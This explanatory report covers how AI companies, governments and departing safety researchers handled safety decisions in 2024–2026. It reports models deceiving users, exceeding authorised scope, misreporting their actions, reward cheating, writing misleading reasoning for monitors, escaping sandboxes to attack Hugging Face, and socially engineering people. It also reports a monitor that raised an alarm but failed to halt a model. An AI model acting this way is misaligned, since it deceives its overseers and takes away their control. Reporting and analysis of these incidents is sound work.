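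Anthropic was less willing to slow down that summer. In an August report, it concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, though not because of safety concerns. Anthropic told Axios for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work.

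### The final say on a launch

Executives sometimes have to decide whether to release a model that does well on tests but that their staff have doubts about. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI released the update, but the model was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later admitted that the release had been a mistake and that it had not been testing for sycophancy before launches.

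In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

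The fault was closely related to a selling point, the model's persistence. Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks its way, but without using access nobody gave it.

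This is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. The problem appeared in the company's own tests before any customer had seen it, and executives gave up a planned release. The commercial sacrifice was moderate because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision did not satisfy all of the company's safety staff. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture "broken".

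OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so OpenAI and other companies may have shelved models for safety reasons without outsiders finding out. Employees sometimes resign and explain why in public when their warnings fail, but they usually go back to work if the warnings succeed. The public record probably makes safety staff look somewhat less influential than they are.

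### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

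Mills's sources gave two main reasons. First, more capable models are better at earning their training rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Second, staff have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models write down less of it and sometimes produce a misleading version for the people or programs monitoring them.

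Some of the insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

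One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would reduce the danger of customers misusing a model, but it would do little about a model that breaks out during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's spokesperson also made this objection, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would not remove the commercial pressure either, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its next one faster.

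The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was reporting the views of a few unhappy people. But the sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large minority or most of the safety staff. Similar worries predate these models. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies.

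By late 2026 the executives were expressing some of the same fears. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and credited commercial competition with driving progress. Staff and executives now seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether the company should keep developing AI before others agree to stop.

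### What outsiders can check

Anyone can confirm that Anthropic changed its pledge by comparing two versions of its safety framework. Release dates are also public. Outsiders can confirm that a team has closed, but they have to rely on the company or its former staff for the reason.

Outsiders can't check how a company divides its computing power. The evidence on OpenAI's Superalignment team consists of Leike's posts and Kahn's anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the team's allocation, but it did not comment. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has OpenAI's description of two test results on a model that nobody outside the company can use. None of the three companies routinely reports how often its executives reject the advice of its safety staff.

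Incidents inside a company can also stay hidden. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to require companies to monitor models while still training and testing them, Fortune (2026) reported. Such a requirement would also bind competitors, which would partly address companies' fear of being the only one to slow down.

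The closest thing to an independent check on that incident is an audit OpenAI asked METR to carry out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they warned that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

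## What happens when a government's demands conflict with safety work?

A government can demand that an AI company loosen its limits on how customers use a model, or that it withhold or withdraw a model. Between February and June 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing the first kind of demand and then forced it to comply with the second. The first would remove a safeguard and the second imposes one, but both take decisions away from the company's staff.

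### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

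Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation. The military version had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but it could not interrupt the model, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not read the prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

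In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, a model that connects millions of lawfully collected records could reveal far more about a person than any single record does.

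Anthropic's safety staff are well placed to judge the first point because they test the model. They have less claim to authority on the second, which is mostly a view about what the law ought to be.

### The department's case and the sanctions

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, held that the law and the president should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. On this view, a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a say in military operations. The department had some evidence for this worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit.

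Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

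On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

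The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Hegseth's formal determination was dated 3 March, but the next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

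Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the sanctions, if they took effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times as much. A safety researcher who argues for a limit on use can perhaps persuade executives to give up one contract, but it is much harder to persuade them to risk their business with every company that also sells to the military.

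### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. The government appealed on 2 April (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026). Lin's full ruling on 27 August was largely in Anthropic's favour.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation did not fit the law it relied on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The department first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin found this fear hard to believe because officials were meanwhile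 discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, was more sympathetic to the department. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

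Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. The majority considered it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, but it trains each new version, and the department will need new versions.

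Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for what the company had said, while the Washington majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

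Each explanation seems to fit some of the sanctions. A dispute over contract terms could explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using it or why a military contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Those wider measures look much more like punishment.

The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the first, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

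Anthropic may not regain the Pentagon's business even if it wins its case. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin also describes a presidential memo from June that may matter more to safeguards staff in the long run. Under the memo, suppliers must get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This addresses the department's reasonable fear of losing a tool during an operation. But safety fixes are modifications too, so staff who discovered a dangerous fault in a model in military use might have to wait for an official's permission to correct it.

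### OpenAI's agreement and the staff who objected

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sound like the two limits Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. However, OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and relied partly on existing law and partly on technical safeguards it would run itself.

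Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that these safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the department had said about them was false. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his view deserves some skepticism. He did have a point about surveillance, because a contract that prohibits only unlawful surveillance leaves open any gaps in the law. But OpenAI's technical safeguards could in principle detect or block a forbidden use, which Anthropic's terms could not, though outsiders cannot test whether the safeguards do this.

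The agreement also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Within days the company added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted it had rushed the announcement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March. She wrote on X that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and offered a workable way to support national security responsibly.

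Kalinowski objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision. The companies' safety frameworks mostly cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They give much less guidance on which customers should have the model and on what terms, so a safety team may have no formal role in a decision like this one.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their executives to refuse the same two uses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a group of employees from the two companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on 13 March. They signed it in a personal capacity.

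Hegseth had told Amodei that the department could choose from many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The letter and the brief show that some of those suppliers' employees shared the concerns. The protests did not stop OpenAI's agreement or persuade the Washington court. They may have helped lead OpenAI to change the wording quickly, although the company was also facing public criticism.

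### When the government wants a model withheld

In June 2026, the government began to intervene in model releases with an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

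On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. The government was concerned about the cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic later fixed. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access to both models overnight. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

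Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a Senate bill requiring approval before a release would formalise what the administration already does. A request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has shown it can take a company's best products off the market.

This could help safety staff a great deal. A safeguards team that wanted more time to look for jailbreaks used to have to argue from a harm that might never happen. Now it can point out that a single jailbreak cost Anthropic 19 days of sales of its two best models. Government testers who see a model before release can also confirm an internal warning, and an executive cannot overrule them as easily as he or she could overrule an employee.

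The framework could also weaken safety staff's position. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. If staff don't know the standard either, they can't design tests for it or argue that their company has fallen short. Government approval could also end an internal argument too early, since executives could treat it as proof that a model is safe even if officials had examined only a few risks. And if reporting a weakness can lead to a ban, companies have a reason to look less hard for weaknesses or to tell fewer people about them.

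The two kinds of demand can also interact, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model may be less willing to refuse the military. Clear published rules would reduce this problem, because officials would have to justify refusing a release on the basis of the model's risks. The June withdrawal, however, does not look like a continuation of the dispute over military use, since it had a specific security reason and ended after a fix.

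Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use, a stage when often only employees can see them now. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the present rate of progress.

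### Investigators and auditors

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is seeking evidence of what AI companies have already done. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

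An executive who knows that investigators may read a safety team's warning has a good reason to answer it properly. But the company's lawyers might discourage staff from putting warnings in writing because investigators may read them, and safety staff would lose a lot if they could no longer do so.

The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare a company's conduct with its public promises. That makes promises more useful to employees who want the company to keep them. It also makes vague promises, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment, safer for the company.

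The White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier AI companies to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Good auditors could give safety staff someone informed to talk to outside their chain of command. They could also compare companies, which no company's own staff can do.

How much the auditing requirement helps will depend on its terms. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has some reason to avoid offending it. With less than four weeks until the deadline, some companies may hire whoever is available. Auditors will also learn less from staff who are afraid to talk to them, as some may be after the dispute over Korbak's dismissal. The requirement would be more useful if it specified what employees may tell an auditor. Whistleblower laws may protect some of those conversations.

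### Who should decide how the state uses AI?

The department is right that nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid some lawful uses, its owners can impose their politics on an elected government. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another company refused to let the military defend an ally that its founder disliked. Soldiers also need to know in advance that their tools will work, and having to call the supplier for an exception would be a serious weakness in wartime.

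But refusing to sell something is different from vetoing its use. Anthropic did not try to stop the department from buying another company's model for either purpose, and Hegseth himself said there were many other suppliers. The argument about democracy would be stronger if one company were far ahead of the rest, because its refusal would then largely decide what the military could do. Congress is also part of the elected government, and Amodei's complaint was that it had not yet decided how far AI surveillance should go. The department's contract term would have let the executive use that gap.

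The opposite worry is that a government can make any safeguard worthless by punishing companies that refuse its demands. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to either agree to the department's demands or risk a designation, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing made a similar argument about US companies in general, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If every supplier gives in, the department's choice of suppliers no longer protects anyone who objects to these uses.

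The events of 2026 support a weaker version of this worry. Anthropic kept both limits, and the government told Lin's court that the company's valuation had risen anyway. But Anthropic had Lin's injunction for most of that time and could afford to fight in two courts at once. A smaller company might well have signed by the deadline.

Lin's ruling offers a reasonable way to respect both concerns. She left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else, but not to punish the company across the rest of its business. The government would keep control of its own operations, and a company that refused its demands would lose a customer. In July a defence bill for the coming year included language to prevent the department from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War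 Summary Judgment* (2026).

Such a rule would protect a company that refuses certain uses, but the department could still find a supplier willing to allow them. A lasting limit on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would therefore have to come from Congress.

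## What did the researchers who resigned say?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

Most of the researchers who have resigned publicly since then have complained about their employers, but often without describing anything that went wrong. How much an outsider can learn from a complaint depends on what the researcher could see from their job and what evidence they offered. Four researchers who left in 2026 differed a lot on both.

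### Sharma's letter about values

Sharma announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 February, in a two-page letter with footnotes. He knew one part of the company's work very well through his research on classifiers and on how Claude can distort its users' judgement.

He used little of this in the letter. He wrote that the "world is in peril", from AI and from a "whole series of interconnected crises", and that human wisdom has to grow as fast as our power to affect the world. He spent much less of the letter criticizing Anthropic. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, "within myself, within the organisation", where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* pointed out that he gave no specifics. He named no decision, did not explain where the pressure came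 from, and did not claim that any safeguard had been weakened.

Since Sharma includes himself in the criticism, he may have been describing how people behave in any demanding job, or he may have been alluding to a particular decision. NDTV reported that people online connected the letter with Claude Opus 4.6, released a few days earlier, and speculated that Anthropic had compromised on safety to launch it quickly. His last research project, which found that users often like the conversations most likely to mislead them, would fit at least as well, though that is also a guess.

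Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic and was proud of his efforts, and that he now wanted to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He did not ask Anthropic to change anything, and his letter contained no specific allegation. Neither news outlet reported a reply from the company.

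### Coxon's charge that the companies are racing

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining rather than safety research. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Someone in that job sees early how fast models are improving and hears what colleagues expect to happen next, but may know much less about how well the safeguards work or why executives approved a launch.

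In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

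The charge against Anthropic is in some ways more worrying. If OpenAI's staff underestimate the danger, someone could in principle persuade them to take it more seriously. But Coxon says Anthropic's staff already take the danger seriously and go ahead because of it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

Coxon's evidence was progress that "we have all witnessed", and he offered no document, test result or unreported incident. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

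Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported that last claim under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

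Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about what staff believe and how little the field can do, but in the remarks that Nolan quotes, neither repeated the accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. The staff's belief could be mistaken, but it is not unique to Anthropic. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate was more pessimistic, since it covered only ten years and the survey set no such limit. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, so Coxon was probably describing a common worry.

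Public events give his claim about racing some support. On 28 August, the month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. But both companies had paused some of their work after that summer's incidents, which a company thinking only about the race would not have done.

Neither company replied at once when Huamani asked for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then responded publicly: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei later published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. By October Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down. The employer and the former employee therefore seem to have agreed on much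 of the danger, but they disagreed about whether a responsible company can keep building the technology in the meantime.

### Benton's complaint that outsiders cannot see enough

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, but Coxon's posts made him want to say more right away. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes as someone who had been managed by Hubinger and knew the alignment researchers well.

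Frontier AI companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help. Benton thinks success could make fast progress uncontrollable. Within a couple of years, he says, people might be living alongside AI agents that are smarter than anyone alive and have different drives from their overseers. In his view, every frontier company still spends too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

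Nearly all of Benton's evidence was already public. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, which he said involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and an incident in which Anthropic's models socially engineered people on the internet (tricked them into giving something away). He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's "partly" through luck. This is a useful admission from someone who had just worked there, but he does not explain why he thought so. He might know of unpublished near misses at Anthropic, or he might just think the two companies took similar precautions.

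He was much more specific about remedies than Sharma or Coxon. He wrote that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be "a win" compared with the much faster pace the companies want. He was optimistic that people could build the technical tools for this, but he saw two obstacles: a lack of political will and the risk that companies would break competition law by agreeing with each other to restrain themselves.

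Benton doubted that the political will would appear "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of self-improvements), without the public ever knowing. He therefore wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to recursive self-improvement. He also called for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them.

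A legislature could turn most of these proposals into law, and the disclosures would let outsiders check some of Benton's own claims. He has a stake in independent assessment because he was about to join METR, which provides it, but he seems to have chosen the job because he already supported the idea. Anthropic appears not to have answered him separately.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

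David Robinson probably had the widest view of the four. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. For those reports he had to gather results from people testing for very different dangers, so he could compare what OpenAI's rules required with what its staff managed to do before a launch. On 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

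Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. He argued that periodic failures are built into this method and get bigger as the systems become more powerful, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account that reproduces much of his essay.

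A company that relies on problems in use to find the flaws in its safeguards must have at least one failure for each flaw it finds that way. Fixing the flaw prevents the same failure from happening again, but the next model will have new abilities and probably new flaws. This approach was tolerable while the worst failures were rude or false answers, but it stops working once a failure causes damage that nobody can repair.

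Nolan reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better, but that the consequences can be more severe when they do not. Both claims could be true and Robinson could still be right. If the number of failures halved with each generation of models while the damage from an average failure tripled, total damage would rise by half each time, even though the models were becoming more reliable.

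Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airlines, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing.

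His best evidence was an incident that happened soon after OpenAI strengthened its security in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's defences failed again, apparently in September, when a model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 新智元. OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a model would not have helped much, because most of the delay seems to have come before anyone gave the instruction. A nuclear engineer would want at least the most serious alarms to trigger a shutdown automatically.

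The comparison with older industries has limits. Airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes and changing their procedures, which is also a form of trial and error. Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that releasing models gradually exposes problems while they are still small. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to predict many of the ways it could fail, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

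Backups may help less in AI too. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. If a single configuration error can disable both barriers, they could fail together close to once in 100 attempts.

Robinson seems to have recognised part of this problem, because his second proposal was for new science. He doubted that current tests can reveal what a model really intends. He wanted researchers to learn how to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and to do so before companies build significantly more powerful ones. To support his sense of urgency, he cited Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September. Christiano had warned of a real risk that rapid acceleration of AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in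 the very near future.

Robinson did not accuse individuals of bad faith. His former colleagues were "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote, but they were sprinting from one launch to the next and rarely had time to consider major changes. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the technology magazine 爱范儿, describes this as the unusual part of the essay, since Robinson thought the problem lay deeper than particular rules or new laws. Robinson, who had led the drafting of the company's main safety rules, concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside it.

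OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

The company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, so Robinson's description of a constant sprint is at least incomplete. But shelving the model doesn't address his main argument. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the September incident also happened before any release, so a careful decision at launch could not have prevented either.

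### Departures that the press linked to safety

News reports often group several departures together, which can make it look as if everyone left for the same reason. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (February 2026) covered at least four senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It acknowledged that their exact reasons varied but described a common thread of key safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising, partly fits that description, as does Sharma.

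Other departures are much weaker examples of resigning over safety. After describing Sharma's letter, NDTV presented the earlier departures of Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur from Anthropic as further losses in AI safety. Both had written that they were leaving to "start something new". Unless they gave another reason elsewhere, these were ordinary career moves.

Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI in late 2024 is harder to classify. She mentioned that many people who had shaped the company's culture had left, and wrote that after Miles Brundage's departure and the closure of his AGI Readiness team, she could pursue safe AI "more effectively externally". TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* acknowledged that she had not directly criticised OpenAI's safety policies, but concluded that they must have fallen below her standards. She may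 well have thought so, but what she wrote supports only the weaker claim that she expected to do more good elsewhere.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, covered Brundage's resignation together with an allegation by another former researcher, Suchir Balaji, that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. The allegation is serious, but it is not a warning about dangerous AI. A court can rule on it, which makes it easier to settle than most complaints about safety culture. Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, such as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, also belong in a separate group because they did not choose to leave.

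### What a resignation statement can prove

The table covers people who cited concerns about safety or ethics as a reason for leaving, though Campbell is a borderline case. A dash means reports of the departure didn't include the person's next step.

| Who and when | Role | Complaint | Checkable fact disclosed? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Senior researcher, Google | Dangers of AI in general | No | Speaking independently |
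| William Saunders, early 2024 | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | Profit ahead of safety | No | Testified to the US Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Only about the terms of his exit | AI forecasting |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Products ahead of safety | Yes, a shortage of computing power | Joined Anthropic |
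| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | No company was ready; limits on publishing | No | Independent policy research |
| Rosie Campbell, late 2024 | Safety and policy researcher, OpenAI | Changes in culture | No | Safety work outside OpenAI |
| Steven Adler, announced January 2025 | Safety researcher, OpenAI | The race is a risky gamble | No | Independent research and writing |
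| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Pressure on values | No | Poetry and writing |
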